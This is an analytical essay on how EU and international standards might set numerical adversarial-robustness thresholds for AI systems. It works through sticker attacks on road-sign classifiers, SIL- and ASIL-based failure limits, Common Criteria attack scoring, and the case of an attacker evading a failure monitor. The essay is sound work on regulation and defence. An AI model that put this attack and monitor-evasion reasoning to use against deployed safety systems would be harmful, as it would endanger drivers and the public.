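The European Commission's *Article 41* lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, in what the Act calls common specifications. It may do so if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or did not sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none likely to be cited within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft.

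A case for using this power on robustness is starting to form. The original request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, and the project for the robustness standard started over in August 2026. But the Act's recitals describe common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution" (quoted in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*). The same recital says the Commission should take account of technical complexity when that is what has delayed a standard (unofficial copy at Springlex, 2024), and this applies to few standards more strongly than to one on adversarial robustness.

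A common specification could contain a numerical threshold. Nothing in Article 41 prevents it, and EU law expressly includes performance levels among the things a technical specification may lay down. For example, the Commission could specify that tunnel cameras must detect at least 95% of stopped vehicles under a stated attack. Providers that met the threshold would benefit from a presumption of conformity. Others would have to justify that their own solution was at least equivalent, so a provider that reached 90% would need to show that something else in the system made up the difference. The threshold would not strictly be compulsory, but every assessor could compare the provider's result with it.

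A numerical limit set by the Commission might not last. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the corresponding part of its specification, and that standard could require providers to choose their own limit. The Commission assesses a standard before citing it, however, so it could refuse to cite one that drops the Commission's limit.

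### General-purpose models and the United States

The EU leaves a similar choice to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The safety and security chapter of the Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Developers who sign it define their own acceptance criteria for each risk, normally as measurable tiers of model capability, and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin and send the framework that sets out these criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

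The code therefore resembles prEN 18228 in what it leaves open, but it carries less legal weight. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, following a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity, but following a code of practice does not. Under the code, a single supervisor receives all the frameworks and can compare developers' criteria. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, by contrast, are spread across the member states, and a provider that assesses its own tunnel camera shows its criteria to nobody unless an authority asks.

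The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known general document, is voluntary and expressly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. An American developer can therefore choose its threshold much as a European provider can, but has no general duty to set one beforehand or defend it to an authority. Some sectors, such as medical devices, have their own regulators and rules.

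### The case for leaving the value to providers

The best argument for provider discretion is that the right test varies greatly, even between products that look alike. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies in which neural networks detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, the researchers ran six attacks at three strengths each, because someone might plausibly tamper with digital slides. In the second, on tuberculosis, the researchers worried that a network trained on X-rays from a Chinese hospital would fail on American X-rays, so they tested for that. A compulsory limit on attack success would have been useful for the kidney cancer network but irrelevant to the tuberculosis one.

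A provider also knows the system in which its model is used, so it can judge whether an error will affect a patient or a driver, or whether another safeguard will catch it first. A committee that sets one threshold for all medical software can't judge this.

The Commission adopted its standardisation request in May 2023, and CEN plans to publish prEN 18228 in March 2027. Attackers adapt much faster than that, and Nolte and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every type of attack or guarantee complete protection against a particular one. A figure that looked strict when the committee agreed on it might be easy to meet, or meaningless, by the time it took effect.

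Finally, a fixed requirement could heavily burden small companies, which may be unable to pay for hundreds of attack campaigns. The amendment addresses this concern by simplifying the documentation for small and medium-sized firms, but states that they must still respect the level of protection that the Act requires. Proportionality is therefore a good reason to make procedures cheaper but a poor reason to lower the threshold, because a pump is no safer for the patient when a small company makes it.

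These arguments are strong against a single threshold for every AI system, but weaker against a threshold for one type of product with a mandatory review date. The differences between the kidney and tuberculosis networks are a reason to write a separate rule for each, and the committee or authority writing the rules could ask providers what they know.

### The case against

The most obvious objection to letting providers set the threshold is their conflict of interest. Meeting a strict threshold can require months of retraining and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, while the harm from a lenient one falls mostly on other people. Concerns about liability and reputation give providers only a weak incentive to be strict, because successful attacks may be rare and difficult to trace. For example, when a model misreads an image, the error gives no obvious sign that somebody tampered with the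 scene.

Choosing the metric gives the provider a second, less visible way to be lenient. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, and that the Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider. They cite research on "fairness hacking", in which developers select whichever measure makes their model look fair. Providers could choose robustness metrics in the same way.

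When manufacturers choose their own values, their products are also hard to compare. One maker of tunnel cameras might report 95% robust accuracy against patterns the size of a sheet of paper, and another 80% against patterns that cover a whole car door. Both could truthfully declare an acceptable residual risk, and the road authority could not tell which system was safer. Over time this could reward the less careful company, whose figures look better and whose product costs less to develop.

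The third objection is about who has the authority to set a threshold, since deciding how many successful attacks are tolerable means deciding how much danger to impose on people who had no say. In 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that it would leave much of the real rule-making to private standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights, and that the European Parliament has no veto over the resulting standards. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright also restricts access to standards, which means that many of the people affected can't easily read the rules.

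Defenders of the system can point out that the Commission assesses each standard before citing it, and that its request requires measures to bring small firms and societal groups into the drafting. The JRC brief describes the committee's difficulty in reaching consensus even on the scope of its work, which suggests that the participants do not all want the same thing.

The objection is stronger against prEN 18228 than against an ordinary technical standard because the committee has left the value judgement to the provider rather than returning it to Parliament or the Commission. The provider has less public authority than the committee and a larger stake in the answer. Critics say the committee has no right to make the judgement, but declining to make it improves legitimacy only if a public body makes it instead.

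### Domain-specific standards under general ones

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered middle course. General standards would define shared terms, principles and the minimum evidence a provider must produce. Domain-specific standards would list the disturbances that matter in each domain, trace their causes, and link them to stages of the system's life cycle. For medical imaging, the list might include tampered slides, a new scanner model and a different patient population.

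Because standards become outdated quickly, the proposal adds a repository that the European standards organisations would maintain. It would link each risk to recommended tests, metrics and thresholds, and show which benchmarks suit which kinds of system. Providers could suggest new methods and report their experience between official updates. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision.

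The proposal fits the Commission's standardisation request, which calls for concrete, verifiable specifications and allows for particular domains and uses where relevant. Tamponi and colleagues point out that when the Commission's assessors review a finished standard, they check, among other things, that its mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that requires an acceptance criterion but doesn't set the level could have trouble passing that check, unless it has very good rules for choosing the level.

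The 2026 amendment obliges the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help companies comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. At the domain layer, such a document for AI in medical devices could set a value for tampered images below which the manufacturer may presume that the risk is acceptable, as IEC 60601-1 does for leakage current.

In the layered proposal, providers' contributions to the repository are informative, and providers still choose the methods that suit their systems. If the thresholds came mainly from what companies reported, they would tend to settle at what existing products could already achieve. Tamponi and colleagues explain convincingly who could identify the relevant attacks for each domain, but they say much less about who should decide how many of those attacks may succeed. A domain committee full of manufacturers would face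 the same objections as the general committee. The proposal would work best if a public body, such as the Commission or a medical-device authority, approved the thresholds in the domain layer and had to give reasons.

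## Deriving a threshold from safety integrity levels

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns already have a method for turning a tolerable amount of harm into a numerical limit on failures. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and sets a maximum failure rate for each. If someone decided how much harm from stickered road signs is tolerable, the same method might yield a maximum attack success rate for a road-sign classifier. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in determining its inputs.

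### From a hazard to a level

Suppose a company keeps hydrogen in a closed room and installs an automatic shutdown that closes the supply valve when a sensor detects a leak. Under IEC 61508, the engineers first estimate how often each dangerous event would happen and how severe it would be. They might expect one serious leak every 10 years, and assume that each would cause an explosion if nothing stopped it. If the company can tolerate one explosion in 2,000 years, the shutdown may fail on at most 1 leak in 200, or 0.5%.

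The engineers then divide the necessary risk reduction among the protective measures. If ventilation independently prevents nine out of ten explosions, the shutdown may fail on at most 1 leak in 20, or 5%. That limit corresponds to SIL 1, whereas a limit of 0.5% corresponds to SIL 2.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
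|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand column applies to functions needed at most once a year, such as the hydrogen shutdown. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs describes the SIL 1 limit in this column as at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. The per-hour column applies to functions needed more often or continuously. A safety function usually involves several components, so engineers add up their hourly failure rates and compare the total with the limit, according to Schneider Electric.

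The table stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because these were the best figures that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time, according to the first part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

IEC 61508 leaves it to the committees that write standards for each sector to specify the level a function needs, and it doesn't prescribe a method for determining that level. Part 5 offers example methods, including a risk graph and a severity matrix, according to the contents list published by IEC. This approach is still much closer to a procedure than the list of considerations in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, because two companies that agree on how often hydrogen leaks and how many explosions are tolerable will arrive at the same level.

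### Why software gets a level without a failure rate

IEC 61508 treats failures caused by software faults as systematic, and accepts that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in its design causes a failure every time the same input meets the same internal state, until somebody corrects it. A valve, by contrast, wears out at an unpredictable moment, and a manufacturer can estimate its failure rate from the records of many identical valves.

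Testing would not fill the gap, because showing with 95% confidence that a program has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours would take about three million hours of representative operation without a failure, or more than 340 years.

According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), the standard requires a calculation with a maximum permissible probability for random faults, and further methods to avoid systematic errors in particularly dangerous situations. Part 3 of the standard covers software, and its abstract (IEC, 2010) describes development techniques graded by the capability the software needs. A developer who meets all the requirements for SIL 3 may claim the SIL 3 target failure rate, although nobody has measured the rate. The claim depends on the industry's judgement that stricter development leaves fewer dangerous faults.

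A classifier's weakness to stickers is systematic in this sense. The same image produces the same wrong answer until someone changes the system, for example by retraining it. Deriving an attack success rate from a SIL therefore applies the arithmetic for random hardware failures, such as a valve wearing out, to a kind of failure that IEC 61508 handles through development techniques. The exercise still has some value, because a tester can measure how often an attack succeeds across many signs. But that rate depends on which signs and attacks the tester chose, whereas a valve's failure rate doesn't depend on anyone trying to break it.

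A committee could instead follow IEC 61508's approach to software and prescribe robustness techniques for each level, without setting a success rate. For example, SIL 1 might require adversarial training, SIL 2 might also require an adaptive attack by an outside team, and SIL 3 might require certified robustness against a stated patch. However, robustness techniques lack the industrial track record behind IEC 61508's measures against systematic faults. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the published defences they examined, so a committee that had recommended any of them would have given manufacturers credit for protection that didn't exist. Requiring particular tests is safer than requiring particular defences, because a good test can show that a defence doesn't work.

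IEC 61508 requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, so a manufacturer applying the standard to a sign reader could not exclude sticker attacks on the grounds that they are deliberate. However, the standard does not cover precautions against such actions and has no method for estimating how often they will happen.

In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008), a critique of the standard's first edition, Peter Ladkin objects that the life-cycle diagram shows hazard analysis only once, near the beginning, although new hazards emerge throughout design and programming. The standard's text allows for further analyses but gives no guidance on where to fit them in. Machine learning makes the problem worse. Which stickers fool a classifier depends on the trained network, so the developer would have to repeat this part of the analysis after training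 and after every later update.

### How the automotive levels differ

Car manufacturers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards that need only ordinary quality management are rated "QM", which is below A. The engineer rates each hazard by severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm). The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one.

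An engineer might rate a car's failure to recognize a Stop sign as worst for severity, because a collision at a junction can kill, and worst for exposure, because cars approach junctions on nearly every drive. If an attentive driver can usually brake in time, controllability would be one step below the worst, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, the same failure would be ASIL D.

This procedure doesn't estimate how often the failure happens. Exposure measures the frequency of junctions, not stickers, so a manufacturer could assign ASIL C without estimating how common attacks are. That avoids the hardest estimate, but an ASIL therefore can't be converted directly into an attack success rate. The numerical targets in ISO 26262 cover random hardware failures, with a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C. Software achieves its level through prescribed methods,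 as it does under IEC 61508.

### A permitted success rate for the road-sign classifier

To get a number, a regulator or manufacturer has to put the frequency of attacks back in. Let T be the tolerable rate of harm from attacks, a the rate of attack attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the chance that a successful attack causes harm. An attempt here means one car passing one stickered sign. Harm then occurs at a rate of a × p × h, and keeping this at or below T requires

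p ≤ T / (a × h)

As an illustration, let T be 10⁻⁷ per driving hour, or one harmful event in ten million hours. Let a be 10⁻⁴ per hour, so that a car driven for an hour a day meets a stickered sign about once in 27 years. If one successful attack in ten causes harm, h is 0.1, and the permitted success rate is

p = 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 10⁻² = 1%

With ten times as many attempts, p drops to 0.1%.

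The limit on dangerous misreadings, T/h, is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the per-hour column of the SIL table. If each attack counts as a demand on the classifier, the permitted failure probability of 1% is the same boundary in the low-demand column. The columns agree only because the attack rate a is 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is the ratio between them. At 10⁻³ attacks per hour, the per-hour limit is unchanged, but the classifier may fail on only 0.1% of attacks, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the low-demand column. Somebody who asks for a "SIL 2 classifier" therefore needs to specify the column.

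T should also be only a share of the total tolerable rate of harmful events. A car can misread a sign because the camera breaks, fog hides the sign or somebody has put a sticker on it, and the rates of these failures add up. If all causes together may produce one harmful event in ten million hours and a tenth of that rate is allotted to attacks, T is 10⁻⁸ per hour and p is 0.1%.

The derivation does not set the perturbation budget. A laboratory measures p for stickers within a budget, such as 2.4% of the image, but a includes everything people put on signs. Suppose 5% of attackers use a larger sticker that always works. They alone would cause harm at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is five times the tolerable rate, even if the classifier withstood every sticker within the budget. With these figures, the budget must cover more than 99% of attempts for any value of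 p to be strict enough. The choice of budget could therefore matter more than the choice between 1% and 0.1%.

### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

Ladkin's critique casts doubt on T, which looks like the most solid of the inputs because it comes from the established part of the method. Like the draft prEN 18228, the first edition of IEC 61508 refers to "the current values of society", and Ladkin points out that it doesn't specify who accepts the risk or how to find out what those values are. His example is German roads, where more than 5,000 people a year were dying at the time, a yearly risk of about 1 in 15,000. People kept driving, so society apparently accepted the risk, and the roads would count as safe by the standard's definition. Yet the police and the state were campaigning to reduce the deaths.

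His figure also shows roughly how lenient the illustrative T is. For somebody who spends an hour a day on the road, 1 in 15,000 a year is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If each harmful event were a death, a T of 10⁻⁷ would allow sticker attacks to raise the risk of dying on the road by 55%. To limit the increase to 1%, a regulator would have to set T at 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, which would lower the permitted success rate from 1% to about 0.02%.

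ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI from January 2024, describes tolerable risk differently, as a level accepted on the basis of the current state of the art. Its list of abbreviations includes three principles that safety engineers use to set such a level, and they could produce very different thresholds:

- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires a company to keep reducing the risk until further measures would be out of proportion to the benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a system meets this test, according to Ladkin. For a classifier, the result would depend on what the available defences cost, including any loss of ordinary accuracy.
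- GAMAB (French for "overall at least as good") compares a new system with the one it replaces. Human drivers read stickered signs without difficulty, so a comparison limited to attacks would permit almost no successes. A comparison of all accidents could permit many more if the system is better than people in other respects.
- MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group and allows a technical system to add a small fraction to it.

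None of these determines who should choose the principle. Under the SIL method, the provider still has discretion, but over the tolerable rate of harm rather than the attack success rate. This is an improvement because a road authority can argue about deaths per million driving hours without knowing anything about adversarial examples.

### Attackers choose when and where

IEC 61508 can use an average failure rate for a worn valve because when the valve fails doesn't depend on how much harm the failure would cause, whereas an attacker can choose when and where to attack. Suppose a laboratory tests stickers at 1,000 junctions and the attack works at 10, a success rate of 1%. Somebody with a copy of the classifier can identify those 10 and attack only there, which raises p to 100%. Attackers may also prefer a blind junction where a missed Stop sign causes harm 80% of the time. If every attacker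 does both, the rate of harm is 10⁻⁴ × 1 × 0.8, or 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 800 times the tolerable rate, even though the classifier met its threshold.

A cautious regulator could use the worst junction instead of the average. With h at 0.8, the formula gives 0.125%. But if a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, the success rate of the best sticker at a particular junction, under fixed conditions, is either 0% or 100%. A limit of 0.125% then requires that the junction not be vulnerable at all, which is a question for certified robustness. A small percentage makes sense only if conditions the attacker can't control, such as the light or the viewing angle, vary from car to car.

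### Nobody knows the rate of attacks

There is no established figure for a, but a manufacturer might try to estimate it from experience. A million cars driven for an hour a day cover 365 million hours a year. If the manufacturer heard of no attacks in that time and assumed there had been none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that a is below about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. For any a below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the formula gives a permitted success rate above 100%, so even a classifier that misread every stickered sign would pass.

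That result would be wrong for two reasons. A misreading leaves no obvious trace of the sticker that caused it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The past rate is also a poor guide to the future, because attacks become more common once someone publishes one that works. If a rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ per hour after a video of a successful sticker spread online, the permitted success rate would drop from 100% to 0.1%. By then the cars would already be on the road, and retraining and retesting the classifier could take months.

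The rate of attempts, a, also depends on the classifier, although the formula treats it as fixed. People are more likely to try an attack that often works, so a and p probably rise together. If they rise in proportion, a classifier on which attacks succeed 2% of the time instead of the permitted 1% also faces twice as many attempts, and harm is four times the tolerable rate. Halving the success rate would likewise cut harm to a quarter.

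The estimate of h is less speculative, since accident researchers can study how often drivers correct a car that ignores a sign. But h can change over a product's life. If a manufacturer turns a driver-assistance system into a driverless one, and harm then follows half of all successful attacks instead of a tenth, p falls from 1% to 0.2% even if the classifier and the attackers stay the same.

### One sticker can fool a whole fleet

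Worn parts in different cars usually fail at different times, whereas a sticker left on a road sign may cause every passing car with the same software to misread it. The average rate of harm can be identical in both cases, but the failures caused by the sticker are concentrated at that sign.

If a is 10⁻⁴ per hour, the fleet of a million cars passes stickered signs 36,500 times a year, which could mean about 37 signs with 1,000 passes each. If each pass independently had a 1% chance of a misreading, there would be 365 misreadings and about 37 harmful events a year, spread fairly evenly. If instead 1% of stickers fool every passing car and the rest fool none, the expected number of harmful events is still about 37 a year, but roughly 69% of years have none. In the other years at least one sticker works, and each one that does causes about 100 harmful events unless somebody removes it early.

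A regulator might accept the scattered accidents and still reject a 31% yearly chance of a hundred accidents with one cause. The SIL tables don't distinguish between the two, because they limit how often, on average, a single safety function in a single installation may fail. A threshold for fleets would need a second criterion, such as a maximum probability that one attack harms more than ten people, and a limit on the time the manufacturer would need to withdraw or update the affected function.

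Redundancy, a common way to meet a strict level with ordinary parts, also helps less against attacks. If two independent sensors each miss 10% of leaks, they both miss a leak only 1% of the time. Two classifiers looking at the same stickered sign are not independent. If 10% of stickers fool each classifier, and every sticker that fools one also fools the other, attacks still succeed 10% of the time. Training the classifiers to differ doesn't reliably solve this, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced one group of networks trained this way to 0% accuracy. A map of speed limits is better protection because a sticker on the sign can't change it.

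### Replacing the attack rate with a bound

A defender of the method could concede all this about a and propose a deliberately pessimistic value, as safety engineers often do when data are poor. The table keeps T at 10⁻⁷ per hour and h at 0.1, and varies only the assumed rate of attacks.

| Assumed attack attempts | a per hour | Permitted success rate p |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million driving hours | 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
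| One in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| One in 100 hours | 10⁻² | 0.01% |
| Every relevant sign, at ten signs an hour | 10 | 0.00001% |

The bottom row sets *a* to one attempt per exposure, which removes the need to predict attackers' behaviour but produces a limit of one success in ten million attempts. To support that figure, a laboratory would need about 30 million independent attempts without a success. The defence that Saxena and colleagues tested could certify only 60% of road-sign images against a small patch, and no sign reader based on current methods is likely to meet such a limit on its own. Assuming one attempt per exposure is also implausible, because attackers will not put stickers on every Stop sign in a country.

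A bound between these extremes, such as one attack per 100 hours of driving, is more reasonable. At that rate, a car driven for an hour a day would meet three or four stickered signs a year, which seems high for a deliberate attack on cars. The resulting limit of 0.01% is demanding, but it can at least be tested in a simulator with about 30,000 attempts. A regulator could set one such value for the whole industry, so that manufacturers' different guesses about attackers would no longer lead to different thresholds. The value would still be a policy choice, since no data support 10⁻² over 10⁻³ attacks per hour.

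Another version of the reply assumes that an attack is under way and drops its frequency from the calculation. The regulator then sets a tolerable probability of harm for a car that passes a stickered sign. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and h is 0.1, the permitted success rate is again 1%. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't rely on an invented attack rate. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is no longer derived from a tolerable rate of road deaths, and so from the SIL table. The regulator has to justify it directly, perhaps by considering how difficult the attack is.

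The derivation is useful mostly for its structure. A manufacturer who follows it must write down an attack rate and a chance of harm, which an assessor can then challenge, and it shows which assumptions matter most. In the table, the choice of a alone moves the limit from 100% to one in ten million. Because the threshold depends so heavily on a guess, it shouldn't be trusted as much as the failure rate of a valve.

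### What the AI safety documents add

ISO/IEC TR 5469 observes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It proposes an example two-axis classification to help engineers decide whether they can still use AI in a safety system.

The usage level describes what the AI does. At level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make automated decisions, while at A2 it only supports the system, for instance with diagnostics. At B1 and B2, engineers use AI during development but not in operation. At C, the AI can affect a safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At D, sufficient separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. The technology class describes how well existing standards fit the system. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion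 in confined spaces* (2026), engineers can fully develop and review Class I systems with existing techniques, Class II systems only in part, and Class III systems not at all.

Unlike SILs, these categories contain no failure rates. The technical report gives only a qualitative overview of the relative risk of each combination. A road-sign classifier that can make the car brake would probably be at A1 if braking is part of a safety function, and as a neural network it would be unlikely to qualify for Class I. The manufacturer can therefore expect difficulty in certifying it, but can't determine from the categories how many stickers it has to withstand.

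ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a clause of little more than a page on adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs, covering general mitigations and attacks on machine-learning models. Another clause covers how to derive acceptance criteria, with the engineer selecting the relevant properties case by case. Whether either clause mentions safety integrity levels in connection with attacks is unconfirmed, but a technical report can't impose a threshold regardless.

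Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, could contain binding requirements. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing this technical specification in several parts. According to DIN's project entry, part 1 contains requirements for AI in safety-related functions and is to be used together with the applicable functional safety standards, so the SIL would still come from a standard such as IEC 61508. Part 3 contains examples of application and, according to BSI, general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, and the hydrogen paper still described the series as under development in October 2026. None of the published summaries mentions a numerical link between a SIL and adversarial robustness.

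ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI safety in cars alongside ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes it as emphasising processes for managing the risks of learned components, including their unpredictable behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. Signs altered with stickers could be such inputs, but an attacker's deliberate search is a different problem from an unfamiliar sign. It is unconfirmed whether ISO/PAS 8800 links any ASIL to a limit on attacks, and the paper's description, which centres on processes, gives no reason to expect that it does.

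### Moving the safety claim away from the classifier

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also describes system designs in which a conventional component keeps the AI within safe limits or takes over from it. This may be the most practical use of SILs for AI, because the SIL can then apply to the conventional component, which engineers know how to assess.

The hydrogen paper applies the idea strictly. Its AI system helps operators understand the situation by predicting how escaping gas will spread, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional safety logic. This design places the AI at usage level D. An attacker who manipulated the prediction could not stop the shutdown from closing the valve, but a false prediction might still send an operator into the wrong room.

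A car could use map data in a similar way and never exceed the mapped speed limit, whatever the classifier outputs. This reduces h in the formula. If the map prevents nine out of ten harmful outcomes, h falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the permitted attack success rate rises from 1% to 10%. Much of the safety argument then depends on the map, so errors such as an outdated speed limit at roadworks matter more.

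*Taming Silent Failures* proposes a monitor named FAME, which detects when the AI component has failed and puts the system into a safe state. Under ISO 26262, this counts as a safety mechanism with a certain diagnostic coverage, meaning the share of dangerous failures that it detects. With coverage c, the success rate of the whole system is

p(system) = p(classifier) × (1 − c)

A classifier that fails on 10% of attacks would meet a 1% limit if a monitor caught 90% of those failures (c = 0.9). The paper presents this as a clear path to certification, which is plausible for accidental failures. For attacks, c has to be measured in an adaptive test where the attacker tries to fool the classifier and the monitor together. If the attacker can evade the monitor every time, c is zero and the failure rate remains 10%.

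### From robustness tests to reliability claims

Some methods estimate a neural network's failure probability, such as the statistical reliability engineering in the draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. The draft does not set a critical probability, but a SIL calculation could supply one.

A reliability claim also requires information about how often each kind of input occurs. One way to include it is to divide the possible inputs into small groups and calculate

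failure probability = Σᵢ (share of use in group i) × (failure rate in group i)

Suppose that 99% of signs appear in good light, where the classifier fails on 0.01% of slightly altered images, and 1% appear in rain at night, where it fails on 2%. The overall failure probability is about 0.03%. This estimate is meaningful for random disturbances, and engineers could compare it with the limit for a SIL.

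An attacker would wait for a rainy night, when the failure rate is 2%, about 67 times the overall rate of 0.03%. The calculation uses shares of use from ordinary driving, and nobody has a comparable distribution for attackers, who change their behaviour once they learn where the classifier is weak. This kind of reliability claim can support a SIL argument about fog, dirt and worn signs, but the overall rate can't be used as p.

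Levels designed for AI would face the same problem. The most obvious candidate is VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a series of German application rules on developing trustworthy autonomous and cognitive systems. These rules may set a limit on successful attacks for some levels, but this is unconfirmed. If they do, the limit would have to be based on either an assumed attack rate, which would be uncertain, or what the attacker can do.

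## Levels defined by the attacker's resources

Laboratories that certify the security of bank cards work out how much time, skill and equipment a successful attack takes, and fail a card if it takes too little. They don't need to know how often criminals attack cards. If a regulator took the same approach to altered road signs, it would not have to guess how many people put stickers on signs, but it would have to decide which attackers a car must withstand.

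### Attackers in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, and could cover a tunnel camera system. Its security levels start at SL 0, which requires nothing. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* lists the others by the kind of attacker:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
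| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

The definitions contain no numbers, so "moderate resources" could mean a month's work or a year's. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) relates its own attacker classes to these levels. It treats the classes as a ranking and notes that their ranges vary with time and context.

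An organisation divides its plant into zones and sets a target level for each, according to IEC. Part 3-3 of the series lists the technical requirements for each level. They cover subjects such as audit storage, timestamps and wireless access, according to iTeh Standards' *IEC 62443-3-3*. A tunnel operator could therefore have accurate logs of every camera decision while the classifier misses a vehicle with a printed pattern on its roof. The levels help describe an attacker, but they don't provide a test that a classifier can pass or fail.

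### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria (2022), the international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, does provide such a test. The evaluator scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, and so on to 19 for over six months |
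| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total is the attack potential the attack requires. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The developer claims one of five levels of resistance, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and the evaluator then attacks the product. The product fails if even one successful attack scores too low for the claimed level. For example, a product that claims VAN.5 fails if an attack worth 21 points breaks it.

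The criterion "no successful attack below moderate attack potential" corresponds to VAN.3, which requires every attack rated 13 points or less to fail. It is easily confused with resistance to a Moderate attacker, which corresponds to VAN.4 and requires every attack rated 19 points or less to fail.

Defining levels by the attacker's resources doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks occur. Common Criteria discusses what motivates attackers, but states that it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from motivation except at the extremes.

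### Scoring attacks on the road-sign classifier

The scores below are illustrative. They assume that anybody can reach a road sign and that an attacker can buy the car's camera unit.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a sticker that somebody has published for this car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute a sticker in a day from a leaked copy of the network | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
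| Buy the camera unit and develop a sticker on a test bench in two months | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |

The classifier would fail at VAN.3 if either of the first two attacks worked, but not if only the test-bench attack did. At VAN.4, it would fail if any of the three worked. A single point can change the verdict. If the evaluator rated access to the sign as "easy" rather than "unlimited", the leaked-copy attack would score 14 and no longer count against a VAN.3 claim.

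The limit of 13 points also determines how much effort the evaluator has to make. With public information and unlimited access, a proficient attacker with standard equipment gets three months and an expert gets two. An expert with a specialised test bench gets two weeks. If the bench can process 100 images a second, it can run about 120 million queries in that time, compared with the 10,000 in the illustrative acceptance criterion for the road-sign classifier. The evaluator can estimate part of this effort instead of carrying it out, but can't call the classifier resistant after only a quick scan with a standard attack suite.

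The level also affects where the evaluator looks for known weaknesses. Common Criteria expects this search to include conference papers and university theses only at VAN.3 and above. Researchers publish many attacks on classifiers in such papers, so VAN.1 or VAN.2 would be a poor choice for a classifier.

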